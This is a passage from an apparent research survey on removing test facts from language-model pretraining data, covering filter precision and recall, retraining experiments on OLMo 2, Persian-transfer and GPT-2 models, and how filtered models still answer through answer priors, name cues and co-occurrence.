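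Some of GPT-5's decisions were lenient. For example, one question asks what herpetologists study, and the correct answer is reptiles and amphibians. GPT-5 accepted a careers page that mentions herpetologists "who study reptiles and snakes", which leaves out amphibians. The prompt includes the correct answer, which may make GPT-5 more likely to accept a partial hint.

Matching by meaning instead of names can have much lower precision. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested filters that remove copies and rewordings of test questions from training exercises. When the filter removed every exercise with a similarity score of at least 0.80, reviewers confirmed that 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes and couldn't decide on two others. Raising the threshold usually reduced the share of mistakes, but it was still 20% at 0.95 and rose to 25% at 0.98. The samples are small and the exercises are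 not statements of facts, but the results are a reason not to rely on embeddings alone to find paraphrases that a list of names would miss.

### Deletion over a whole test set

Precision for one fact says little about how much text the researchers will lose, because they delete the text for all of the facts at once. If $F_e$ is the set of units flagged for fact $e$, and $E$ is the set of test facts, the filter deletes the union

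$$F=\bigcup_{e\in E}F_e,\qquad |F|\le\sum_{e\in E}|F_e|$$

When the filter flags some paragraphs for more than one fact, it deletes fewer paragraphs than the sum of the counts for each fact. Suppose it flags 1,000 paragraphs for the fact about Einstein's death and 400 for the fact that he was born in Ulm, and 250 paragraphs are in both sets. The filter deletes 1,150 paragraphs, not 1,400.

Adding facts to the test set increases the amount of text deleted, but less than proportionally, because some sentences match more than one fact. Subject match flagged 8.5% of the Persian tokens for 437 subjects. With ten times as many subjects of similar fame, the total could reach 85% if no two subjects appeared in the same sentence. If mentions of different subjects were independent, it would be $1-0.915^{10}$, or about 59%. Real subjects appear together more often than that, which reduces the total,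 but a test set of several thousand facts would still remove much of the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues saw some of this slowing with co-occurrence match, which flagged 6.1% of the tokens for 121 facts in one stretch of training data and 8.5% for 367 facts in another.

Because the filter deletes any unit of text that matches at least one test fact, a deletion is a false alarm only if the unit states none of the test facts. "Einstein, who was born in Ulm, moved to Princeton in 1933" doesn't state where he died, but the filter is right to delete it if his birthplace is also a test fact. Adding up the false alarms for each fact would therefore overstate how much harmless text the filter removes, so an audit should check each deleted unit against the whole test set.

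### Why recall is rarely measured

To measure precision, researchers can label a sample of the flagged text. To measure recall, they also need to know how many statements the filter missed, but a complete list of statements would make the filter unnecessary. Nadkarni et al. and Sindlinger et al. both warn that their matching may miss relevant text. The GPT-5 audit can't measure how much text they miss, because it covers only documents that one of the methods had already found.

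Existing collections of labelled sentences are of limited use for measuring recall. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tests how well different methods find sentences that state a given fact, using sentences from *T-REx* as the correct answers. Simple word-based search did better than the paper's own method, TrackStar, which looks for the training examples that most affect a model's answer. The paper concludes that finding statements of a fact is "highly lexical" and suits string matching. This is encouraging for a filter based on names, but the links in *T-REx* were themselves created by a program that looked for entities in the text. A sentence that names Einstein in an unusual way is therefore likely to be missing from the correct answers too, so the test doesn't penalise word-based search for missing it.

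The same paper also shows a limit of recall as a measure. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model one additional training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52 points on average, and passages chosen by TrackStar raised it by 0.90. So some text that never states a fact can raise the probability of the answer more than text that does, and a filter with perfect recall would leave it in.

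Researchers can estimate recall by sampling the text that the filter did not flag. *RARE* (2026) did this for a different kind of filter, in which a language model rejects unsuitable material for a set of test questions. For one stage of the filter, people labelled 120 rejected items and 120 accepted ones. They agreed with 69 of the rejections and judged that the filter should also have rejected 8 of the accepted items. The paper gives the recall as 69 ÷ (69 + 8), or 89.6%.

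That calculation is correct only if the filter rejects half of everything it sees. The general estimate weights each sample by the amount of text it represents:

$$\hat R=\frac{N_F\,p}{N_F\,p+N_U\,q}$$

where $N_F$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged units, $p$ is the precision, and $q$ is the share of unflagged units that should have been flagged. In *RARE*, $p$ is 69/120 and $q$ is 8/120. If the filter had rejected one item in ten instead of half, the same labels would give a recall of only 49%.

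The unflagged part of a pretraining corpus is so large that even a tiny $q$ can mean many missed statements. If a filter flags 6 million of a corpus's one billion sentences with 60% precision, it finds 3.6 million statements. At 95% recall, it misses about 190,000, or one in every 5,200 unflagged sentences. Researchers would have to label about 52,000 random unflagged sentences to find ten of them. If they labelled 3,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident that $q$ is below 0.1%, but this would only guarantee a recall of at least 78%. For a single fact with 100 missed statements, the rate is one in ten million sentences, which makes random sampling impractical.

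A language model could label more sentences, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in a thousand, its false positives would outnumber the real misses by about five to one, and people would have to check every sentence it flagged.

It is better to sample sentences where misses are likely. For Einstein's place of death, these are sentences that name him but not Princeton, sentences that name Princeton just after a mention of him, and sentences that say someone died in Princeton without naming a listed person. Researchers can sample each group separately, estimate its misses and add the estimates. The total leaves out misses outside these groups, so the recall calculated from it is an upper limit.

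Researchers can also estimate recall by finding statements without using the filter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* took useful factual documents from the top five search results and looked for them in its data. Of these documents, 35% had survived the final selection, 24% were in the raw corpus but had been discarded, and 41% had never been in it. The pipeline therefore kept 59% (35 ÷ 59) of the documents it could have kept. To test a fact filter in the same way, researchers could search the web for Einstein's place of death, collect pages that state it, and check whether the filter flagged those that are in the corpus. Search engines favour pages that answer a question plainly, so this would probably overestimate recall, but it could quickly reveal a missing alias.

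### Which error harms which study

A missed statement leaves a test fact in the corpus, and a false match changes text that should have stayed the same. In a study of transfer between languages, missed statements can explain a high score but not a low one. Oji and colleagues found little transfer, so false matches are the greater threat to their main conclusion, which makes their corpus with neutral replacement sentences important.

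In a test of attribution methods, missed matches can make a good method seem to fail, and false matches can make a method look better than it is. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, count a retrieved sentence as a success if it names both entities of the fact, so a method gets credit for retrieving "Einstein worked in Princeton" when the question is where he died.

Deleting text for one fact can also change the answers to others. The filtered model of Sindlinger and colleagues correctly answered some questions that their full model got wrong. They suggest that deleting sentences about Warsaw, for example, makes the model less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of other countries, so it can answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic without having learned anything new about Prague.

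False alarms do the most damage when the experiment depends on the harmless sentences that are deleted. For example, researchers might test whether a model can learn Einstein's place of death merely from seeing his name near "Princeton", and a filter with low precision would delete the text they want to study.

Many studies still have good reason to prefer false alarms to misses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. To remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI, it deliberately favoured recall over precision, and its keyword rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. It replaced the flagged documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus. All of the final models did about equally well on tests of general ability, which suggests that the false alarms did no broad damage. But such tests are too coarse for a study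 of individual facts, because a model's average score can stay the same while it loses most of the facts it had learned about a few hundred people.

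## What retraining without the matched text shows

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) reports that models answer a question more accurately when more pretraining documents mention its entities together. This correlation can't show that the documents cause the accuracy, but retraining can. In an early experiment of this kind, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all documents that mention a test question's entities together and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The deleted documents made up about 30% of the text, an unusually large share, and a model that loses that much text may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the test questions.

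Three newer experiments can delete much less text, and two of them add controls for side effects. In all three, the model still answers many questions correctly after researchers remove the text that names both subject and object. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the experiment's design, so the main figures are not directly comparable.

### One early stretch of OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated parts of OLMo 2's training instead of training a full model. OLMo 2's developers had published the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers could therefore start from an early checkpoint, alter the text that came next and repeat that stretch of training with the same settings. They did this for two stretches of training in each of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters,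 and ran every condition five times.

The test facts came from 12 ParaRel relations. For each stretch of training, the researchers selected the facts that the original model first answered correctly at the end of that stretch. They then replaced the documents that name both entities of a fact or, in a more drastic version, every document that names at least one. The last column of the table gives the altered stretch as a share of all training up to its end, assuming that every step processes the same amount of text.

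| Model and training steps | Facts | Documents replaced, both names | Documents replaced, either name | Stretch as share of training so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% | 25% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% | 17% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% | 7% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% | 5% |

Replacing the documents that name both entities lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score for always answering with a relation's most common object. Replacing the documents that name either entity suppressed learning completely in all four stretches.

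The last column gives a reason to be cautious about the first of these results. In the 7B model's first stretch, the researchers altered only the last 150 of 2,150 steps. If documents naming both Einstein and Princeton appear at a steady rate, 93% of those in the first 2,150 steps came before the filtering began. The model couldn't yet answer the question at step 2,000, but it may have been close. The experiment therefore shows that the most recent co-occurrence documents help a model learn a fact, and that it can often learn the fact without them. It doesn't show what would happen if the model had never read any such documents. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest applying the method to a longer part of training.

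The drastic version is harder to interpret because it replaced between 28.2% and 53.4% of the tokens in a stretch. The researchers checked for general damage by testing all the other facts in the 12 relations, and accuracy on these barely changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the relations contain 9,253 facts and the model had presumably not learned many of them yet, so there was little accuracy to lose. The replacement also removed every recent mention of the objects, some of which are countries or languages. A model trained for 500 steps without the word "Russia" may become less likely to give it as an answer to any question, whether or not it has lost a particular fact.

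Other versions of the experiment support the link between the matched documents and the facts. When the replacements were documents about the same relation but other entities, accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss seems to come from removing the particular pair of names and not from a shortage of text about capitals or birthplaces. The researchers also did the reverse, moving documents that name both entities from the following stretch to an earlier point in training, and the model got more of the corresponding facts right earlier. This worked even though many of those documents don't state the fact, according to the GPT-5 audit.

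Many exam questions have no obvious subject and object to search for. For each question in three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 or DPR ranked highest. They repeated each run three times. The table shows accuracy on questions that the original model had just learned.

| Model and test | Same data again | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Majority baseline |
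|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Replacing the BM25 documents removed between 22% and 66% of the accuracy above the baseline. In early trials, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed little. The OpenBookQA rows cover only about 50 questions each, so they are the least reliable.

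The column "Same data again" may be the most useful one for judging other experiments. The researchers retrained the model from the same checkpoint on the same text in the same order, yet it missed 10% to 22% of the questions that it had answered correctly the first time. They attribute this to small differences that arise when many processors share the work of training. Newly learned answers are probably less stable than old ones, so a finished model may vary less. Still, if an experiment compares one full model with one filtered model, chance probably explains some of the questions that only the full model answers correctly.

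### Persian text without the Persian facts

Oji and colleagues filtered the data for a whole stage of training instead of a short stretch. Their 500 triples make up a dataset called SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer). Of these facts, 386 have subjects known around the world and 114 have subjects from the Persian-speaking world. Each entry also records how often the subject appears in the English and Persian corpora and how many sentences name both the subject and the object.

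Five of their seven models started as the same English model and then trained on different versions of the Persian corpus. To keep the models from forgetting their English facts, the researchers mixed in 8.3 billion tokens of English text and code from the first stage. Accuracy in English fell only slightly, from 55.2% before the Persian stage to between 51.6% and 54.2% after it, so differences in English knowledge are unlikely to explain the differences in Persian.

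The table shows accuracy in Persian when the wrong candidates are close to the right one.

| Training text in Persian | Persian tokens removed | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | none | 46.6% | 233 |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 236 |
| Sentences naming subject and object removed | 0.61% | 40.0% | 200 |
| Sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% | 162 |
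| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 140 |
| No Persian text | – | 26.0% | 130 |
| Full corpus, but no English stage | none | 35.0% | 175 |

Training on the full Persian corpus adds 20.6 points to the English model's score. Co-occurrence removal takes away 6.6 of these points, or about a third, and subject removal takes away 14.2, or about two thirds. Removing the sentences that name both entities lowers the score by about 11 points for each percent of the corpus removed, compared with about 1 point per percent for the additional sentences that subject removal deletes.

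The drop to 32.4% can't be due to the amount of deleted text, because the random-removal control scored slightly higher than the model trained on the full corpus. The study reports only one model for each condition, so this control is also the closest it has to a repeated run. The control and the full-corpus model had the same evidence about the test facts and finished three questions apart, which suggests that chance has little effect on the total score, though they could have answered different questions correctly.

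The control deletes random sentences, however, while subject removal deletes sentences about well-known people, countries and companies. A model learns more from these sentences about what such entities are like in general, such as which cities people tend to be born in. A closer control would delete every sentence about 437 other subjects of similar fame and then test the original 500 facts. If accuracy stayed near 47%, that would show that the loss comes from removing text about the test subjects themselves.

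The losses were largest for relations that the full model knew well. With subject removal, accuracy fell from 96% to 48% for naming the country a city is the capital of, and from 92% to 52% for naming a country's continent. It fell by only 4 to 20 points for occupation, software developer and languages spoken. Each relation has just 25 questions, so one question is worth 4 points, and the smaller differences may not mean much.

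### Missing facts and missing names

Oji and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence removal on sentences leaves usable evidence of the facts in the Persian corpus. They suspect that the model connects a subject in one sentence with an object in another, so they treat subject removal as the proper test of whether facts transfer from English.

The paper's argument starts from the gap between 40.0% and 32.4%. Both filtered models know about the same amount in English, so transfer should help both equally. If the model that lost only the co-occurrence sentences does better in Persian, it must have learned something from the remaining Persian sentences about the subjects.

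But subject removal also keeps the model from seeing the subject's Persian name, and the model can't use shared letters to connect that name to the English one. Some of the gap may therefore come from worse transfer between languages rather than from fewer Persian facts.

In another argument, the researchers partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that a model gets wrong in English, where it probably has no fact to transfer. On these questions, the co-occurrence-filtered model is right in Persian 30.1% of the time and the subject-filtered model 24.4%. The English model scores 24.1%, so subject removal seems to take away everything that Persian text had taught.

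These percentages come from small numbers. The co-occurrence-filtered model gets 236 questions wrong in English and answers about 71 of them correctly in Persian. For the subject-filtered model, the figures are 242 and about 59. The argument therefore depends on a difference of about 12 questions between two models, each trained only once. On the same measure, the full-corpus model gets about 76 right and the random-removal model about 69, although both had all the evidence. The difference of 12 is larger than this difference of 7, but not by enough to be conclusive.

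Neutral replacement tests this more directly because it puts the names back without the facts. If missing names were the main problem, the model trained on neutral sentences should do better than the subject-filtered model. It does worse, scoring 28.0% against 32.4%. On its own, this result suggests that unfamiliar names are not what lowers the subject-filtered model's score.

However, the neutral sentences may also cause a problem, because there are only 100 for each type of entity. If a subject appears in 35,000 sentences, each neutral sentence would be repeated about 350 times with that subject. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may learn a shallow Persian version of the person that weakens the link to its English knowledge, or that so much duplicate text may harm the model.

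The researchers also tested all the models with questions instead of declarative sentences. The next table shows average accuracy over five templates of each kind. The declarative column differs slightly from the earlier table, where they averaged the scores of the five templates before choosing an answer.

| Training text in Persian | Declarative templates | Question templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 46.2% | 36.4% |
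| Random sentences removed | 45.3% | 36.0% |
| Co-occurrence removal | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| Subject removal | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Neutral replacement | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| No Persian text | 25.4% | 24.3% |

With question templates, the order of the last two filters reverses. Putting the names back now improves accuracy by 2.9 points, as one would expect if unfamiliar names were part of the problem. Oji and colleagues treat the reversal as a sign that the ranking of these two models depends on the format.

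The results with question templates also weaken the researchers' argument about co-occurrence removal. The model trained on neutral sentences saw none of the original Persian sentences that name a test subject, while the co-occurrence-filtered model saw the great majority of them. If models learn the facts from those sentences, the co-occurrence-filtered model should be much more accurate. It leads by 11.8 points with declarative templates but by only 0.9 points with question templates, which is less than its accuracy typically varies from one question template to another. So the best evidence that models learn the facts from leftover Persian sentences nearly disappears when the same facts are tested with questions.

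One possible reason is that the neutral sentences are themselves declarative. A model that has read a name thousands of times in the same 100 statements may predict one of them whenever a statement contains that name. This could disturb declarative tests more than questions. Nobody has tested this. Using many thousands of varied neutral sentences would help, since it would restore the names with less repetition.

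Despite the reversal, co-occurrence removal lowers accuracy in both formats, and subject removal lowers it further in both. It is uncertain how much of the further loss comes from missing facts and how much from missing names. This uncertainty also affects the study's main finding, because subject removal may make transfer look weaker than it would be for a name the model has seen in Persian.

### Facts lost and facts gained

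Sindlinger and colleagues trained complete models from scratch, with no unfiltered stage before or after the filtered training. They did this to test influence functions, a kind of attribution method, on facts that only the full model had learned.

Their main models have 356 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One pair trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In each pair, one model trained on the full corpus and the other on a version without the matched sentences. The filter removed 0.61% of the sentences from Common Corpus and 1.20% from Wikipedia. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the correct object first under all three BEAR templates, which almost never happens by random guessing.

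Filtering lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These drops look small partly because the filtered models also answered some questions that the full models had missed, which offset much of the loss.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the full model | 113 | 659 |
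| Lost in the filtered model | 52 | 261 |
| Kept in the filtered model | 61 | 398 |
| Gained in the filtered model | 30 | 158 |
| Learned by the filtered model | 91 | 556 |

The change in accuracy is the difference between gains and losses, divided by all the facts tested:

$$\frac{30-52}{601}\approx-3.7\%\qquad\qquad\frac{158-261}{3221}\approx-3.2\%$$

The full model hadn't learned about four fifths of the facts in the denominator, so filtering couldn't reduce accuracy on them. Of the facts the full model had learned, the filtered model lost 52 of 113 (46%) on Common Corpus and 261 of 659 (40%) on Wikipedia. By this measure the filter had a large effect, though the filtered model retained most of the learned facts.

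Even these figures are uncertain, because on both corpora the filtered models learned roughly 6% of the facts that the full models hadn't. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the removal of competing answers, but chance is equally plausible. The two models in a pair started with the same parameters but read their text in different orders, and the researchers trained each pair with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Two models trained on the full corpus in different orders would also differ in which facts they learned.

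The strict definition of learning makes such disagreements more common, since a model no longer counts as knowing a fact if the correct object ranks second under even one template. The repeated OLMo 2 runs missed 10% to 22% of newly learned answers on identical data, so this kind of instability can be substantial. Those rates can't be used to correct the GPT-2 results, because the GPT-2 models differ in size, data and stage of training.

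If neither model in a pair was luckier overall, chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so the gains allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect. If all 158 gains on Wikipedia were due to chance, about 158 of the 261 losses would be too, and the filter would have caused the remaining 103. If none of the gains were due to chance, the filter would have caused all 261 losses. That range is 16% to 40% of the learned facts. On Common Corpus, the same reasoning gives 22 to 52 facts, or 19% to 46%.

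Random changes in individual facts are unlikely to explain everything. If each changed fact were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as 52 to 30 would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 261 to 158 less than once in a million. But this calculation assumes that each fact changes independently. A different order of training text can make a whole model slightly better or worse, which would shift many facts at once. One seed isn't enough to separate such a shift from the effect of the filter. Training a second model on each full corpus, in a new order, would show how many facts change without any deletion.

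Two further results from the same study show that the headline figures are unstable. A smaller model, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus, lost 40 of its 73 learned facts and gained 12, and its accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead of 3.7. When the researchers divided each sentence's score by its length, the filtered model did better than the full one on Common Corpus, with 8.9% against 7.4%. On Wikipedia it still did worse, but only by 0.8 points. Length-normalised scoring is not an entirely fair test here, because the researchers chose which facts to filter using the plain sum, and the 1.5-point gain amounts to nine of 601 facts. Even so, the drop on Common Corpus is weak evidence because its direction depends on the scoring rule.

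### Why the three results differ

The table compares the main conditions of the three experiments. For Nadkarni and colleagues, it covers only the ParaRel facts.

| | Nadkarni and colleagues | Oji and colleagues | Sindlinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 and 7 billion | 572 million | 356 million |
| Text filtered | one early stretch | the whole Persian corpus | the whole corpus |
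| Text left unfiltered | all earlier training | all English training | none |
| Facts scored | those just learned | all 500 | all with at least 10 co-occurrence sentences |
| Narrow filter | documents naming both entities | sentences naming both entities | sentences naming both, or one if it is rare |
| Share removed | 0.5–4.7% of documents | 0.61% of tokens | 0.61% and 1.20% of sentences |
| Accuracy afterwards | 30.7–66.5 points above the majority baseline | 40.0%, down from 46.6% | 15.1%, down from 18.8%; 17.3%, down from 20.5% |
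| Broad filter | documents naming either entity, 17.3–43.7% | sentences naming the subject, 8.50% of tokens | not tested |
| Accuracy afterwards | learning fully suppressed | 32.4% | – |
| Runs per condition | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which facts the researchers scored. Suppose a filter makes a model forget half of the facts it has learned. In the OLMo 2 experiment, which scores only learned facts, accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to somewhat above 50%. In the Wikipedia experiment, it would fall from about 20% to 10%, because the model had learned only a fifth of the facts. In the Persian experiment, the score would fall from 46.6% to about 36%, halfway to the floor of 26.0%. The same loss of knowledge would appear as a drop of nearly 50 points in one study and about 10 in the others.

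The results are closer together when each drop is expressed as a share of the accuracy above the floor. The Persian model loses 32% of that accuracy after co-occurrence removal. The net loss for the GPT-2 models is 20% on Common Corpus and 16% on Wikipedia, if the floor is close to zero.

Even on this scale, it is surprising that the Persian model kept less of its accuracy than Sindlinger and colleagues' model. They filtered all of their model's training text and also deleted sentences that name only one of the entities if that entity is rare, whereas the Persian model could still draw on unfiltered English text.

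Chance could account for part of this, since neither study repeated its runs. In the GPT-2 models, gains also offset the losses, which makes the filter look less effective in a net figure. The filter also spared many names, because its limit of 30,000 sentences protects the countries and large cities that are often the answers. The broad OLMo 2 filter had no such limit and replaced every document that named a country or a language in the test facts. That is why it removed up to half of the text, and may be why it was the only filter to suppress learning completely.

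The OLMo 2 filter also differs in replacing whole documents rather than sentences, so it removes the sentences with pronouns that the other two filters miss. But it was applied to only a small part of the text the model had read, so the experiments can't show whether filtering whole documents throughout training would have erased more of the facts.

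## Why a model can still answer after the matched text is gone

After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the matched sentences from Wikipedia, their model could still answer 398 of the 659 questions that the full model had learned to answer. The filter may have missed some statements of these facts, but a model can also answer correctly without seeing a fact stated, by guessing well, following a loose association between two names or combining other facts. These explanations predict different patterns of right and wrong answers, so researchers can test them separately, although several of the tests require training another model.

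### Facts spread over neighbouring sentences

Sentence-level co-occurrence matching misses a fact when one sentence names Einstein and the next names Princeton. The model can still learn the fact because it predicts each token from a long stretch of preceding text, which still includes "Einstein" when it predicts "Princeton".

Oji and colleagues suspect this source but didn't test it. The lower score after subject removal doesn't settle the question, because subject removal also deletes every other hint about the person.

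A more direct test would repeat the co-occurrence match on paragraphs, removing every paragraph that mentions both Einstein and Princeton. The model would still learn his name and much else about him from paragraphs that don't mention Princeton. If accuracy fell from 40.0% to nearly the 32.4% of subject removal, the removed paragraphs would be the main source of the remaining answers. Some of these paragraphs only say that he worked in Princeton, so a language model would have to sort them before anyone could attribute the drop to statements about his death.

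Another check needs no retraining. For each fact, researchers can count the paragraphs in the filtered corpus that still name both entities, then test whether the model still answers correctly more often for facts with many such paragraphs. They should compare subjects of similar fame, because the corpus is likely to contain more text of every kind about famous people.

### Answer priors

An answer prior is a preference for certain objects regardless of the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in". Such a model will be right about many people born in London without having learned anything about them.

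*From Data to Knowledge* tested eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on BEAR facts. For 966 of these facts, no sentence in the models' Wikipedia training text names both entities. The models still answered 14% to 19% of these questions correctly, according to charts in the paper, published in the Association for Computational Linguistics volume *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)* (2025). Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR as a whole.

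The table gives results for the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which is close in size to the model whose pretraining data Sindlinger and colleagues filtered.

| Sentences naming both entities | Facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 966 | 17% |
| 1 | 623 | 18% |
| 8–15 | 1,148 | 27% |
| 64–127 | 492 | 41% |
| 512–1,023 | 142 | 75% |

Having one matching sentence in the pretraining data instead of none makes almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Most correct answers about rare facts therefore seem to come from something other than the sentences a co-occurrence filter would delete.

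The study also fits a curve to the results of all eight models. If $x$ is the number of matching sentences, the probability of a correct answer is

$$F(x)=1-\frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly a particular model learns from more sentences and $x_0$ is the same for all models. (The full formula has another term for errors in the test, which came out as zero.) The best fit has $x_0=0.88$, so $F(0)$ is 12%. The researchers give two possible reasons why this isn't zero. Their simple matching may have missed some statements, or the models may have made educated guesses from related facts.

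Sindlinger and colleagues mention answer priors as one cause of these results, but priors alone can't easily explain them, because BEAR balances its answers. But the 966 facts are only part of BEAR. They may be less balanced than the full set or come from relations with fewer candidate answers, so their chance level could be higher than 4.7%.

The results during training also suggest that the model was using more than a fixed preference. After about 2% of its training, the largest model got 9% of the facts right among those whose entities had not yet appeared together in a sentence. By the end it got 17% right, even though only the rarest facts were still in this group. The model was probably learning something useful about the entities from other sentences.

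Researchers can measure the prior by replacing the subject with a neutral phrase, as in "This person died in {object}", and scoring the candidates again. Always choosing the candidate with the highest neutral score shows how many questions the prior alone would get right. They can also subtract the prior from each score:

$$A(s,o)=S(s,o)-S(\varnothing,o)$$

Here $S(s,o)$ is the usual score of object $o$ for subject $s$, and $S(\varnothing,o)$ is its score with the neutral phrase. The difference $A(s,o)$ measures how much the subject's name adds to the score. This check is necessary for both the full and the filtered model, since deleting text can also change the prior.

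### What a name suggests

An association, unlike a prior, depends on the subject. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, and "Apple Watch" contains the name of its manufacturer. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects like "Apple Watch" from BEAR by comparing the spelling of subjects and objects, but clues from a name's cultural origin are harder to remove.

Oji and colleagues tested how the choice of wrong candidates affects accuracy. After subject removal, their model chose the right Persian answer 42.4% of the time when the wrong candidates were random objects from the same relation, and 32.4% when they were close to the right one. The English-only model scored 31.4% and 26.0%, so the filtered model gained 11.0 points with random candidates and 6.4 with close ones. Using only random candidates would therefore have made transfer appear considerably larger.

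Some of the extra points come from partial knowledge of the fact rather than from shallow cues. A model that has learned only that Einstein died somewhere in New Jersey can use that, rather than a guess from his name, to reject Paris and Tokyo, but not Trenton.

Cultural cues are easier to see when the questions are split by the subject's origin. The next table covers only facts that each model gets right in English and shows how often it also gets them right in Persian.

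| Model and wrong candidates | Internationally known subjects | Persian-related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removal, close | 41.5% | 25.0% |
| Subject removal, random | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| English only, close | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| English only, random | 31.8% | 44.2% |

With random candidates, the filtered model appears to transfer facts about Persian subjects better than facts about world-famous ones, but with close candidates the order reverses. The 25.0% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 24 facts, but the change of more than 30 points is hard to attribute to chance.

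The English-only model also benefits from random candidates on Persian subjects, which is odd for a model without a Persian training stage. It may have learned some Persian from stray passages on English web pages, or it may respond to similarities in spelling.

### Telling recall from heuristics

Saynova and colleagues tried to separate recall from shortcuts more generally, in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first checked whether the answer was of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace. They classed an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question, and as guesswork otherwise. They then checked confident answers for three shortcuts: overlap between the subject's name and the answer, a personal name that suggests the answer, and a phrase that favours the same answer whoever the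 subject is. They counted an answer as exact recall if it was correct and confident, showed no shortcut and concerned a subject popular enough for the model to have learned about it.

To collect clear examples of shortcuts, the researchers asked models about invented people. The models can't have stored facts about these people, yet they often answered confidently. The researchers also examined 1,209 questions from CounterFact, a dataset that earlier work had used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL answers all 1,209 correctly, but the researchers judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts.

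These categories also look different inside the models. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject's name in the input, restore one internal state at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, restoring middle-layer states at the end of the subject's name had the largest effect, while no position stood out for shortcuts. A small classifier used these measurements to sort examples into exact recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

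A classifier like this could help explain a filtered model's answers, but it may partly have learned to recognise familiar names. Saynova and colleagues used invented names in their shortcut examples and well-known ones in their recall examples. After subject removal, even "Einstein" is unfamiliar in Persian, so the classifier might mistake an answer transferred from English for a shortcut.

As a simpler control, researchers can invent a person with a similar name for each real subject and score the same five candidate answers. If the model chooses Shiraz as often for the invented poet as for the real poet born there, the form of the name is enough to explain its answer.

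### Names that occur together without the fact

A model can also link a particular person to a particular city without learning how they are related. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* tests for this with two ratios. One compares the right object with a wrong one, and the other, called the negation ratio, compares a statement with its denial:

$$\text{negation ratio}=\frac{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

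Andoria and Copperton are invented, so the models had not learned about them earlier. The ratio should be well above 1 if a model has learned the fact. If it has only learned that the names go together, it assigns "Copperton" about the same probability in both sentences.

The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on direct statements of such facts, each in ten wordings. The models assigned the right object a much higher probability than wrong ones, but their negation ratios were close to 1. They answered every simple question correctly. On questions that require two of the facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, they were right only 35% to 39% of the time, while models trained on indirect descriptions of the same facts were right 81% to 93% of the time.

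A filtered model could likewise rank the candidates correctly from only a link between two names, especially if the filter also had to match the relation, because such a filter keeps sentences that name both entities without stating the fact. However, the experiment fine-tuned already trained models on a few dozen facts, and small models that learn from billions of tokens may behave differently.

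Retraining studies could calculate the negation ratio from their existing models. Some small models may ignore "not", so researchers should first try the ratio on well-known facts that the filter left alone. If the ratio is near 1 for those too, it can't distinguish a fact from a link.

### Inference from related facts

A model may also work out a deleted fact from others that remain. Take an invented professor, Maria Lind, and the test fact that she lives in Paris:

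1. Lind teaches at the Sorbonne.
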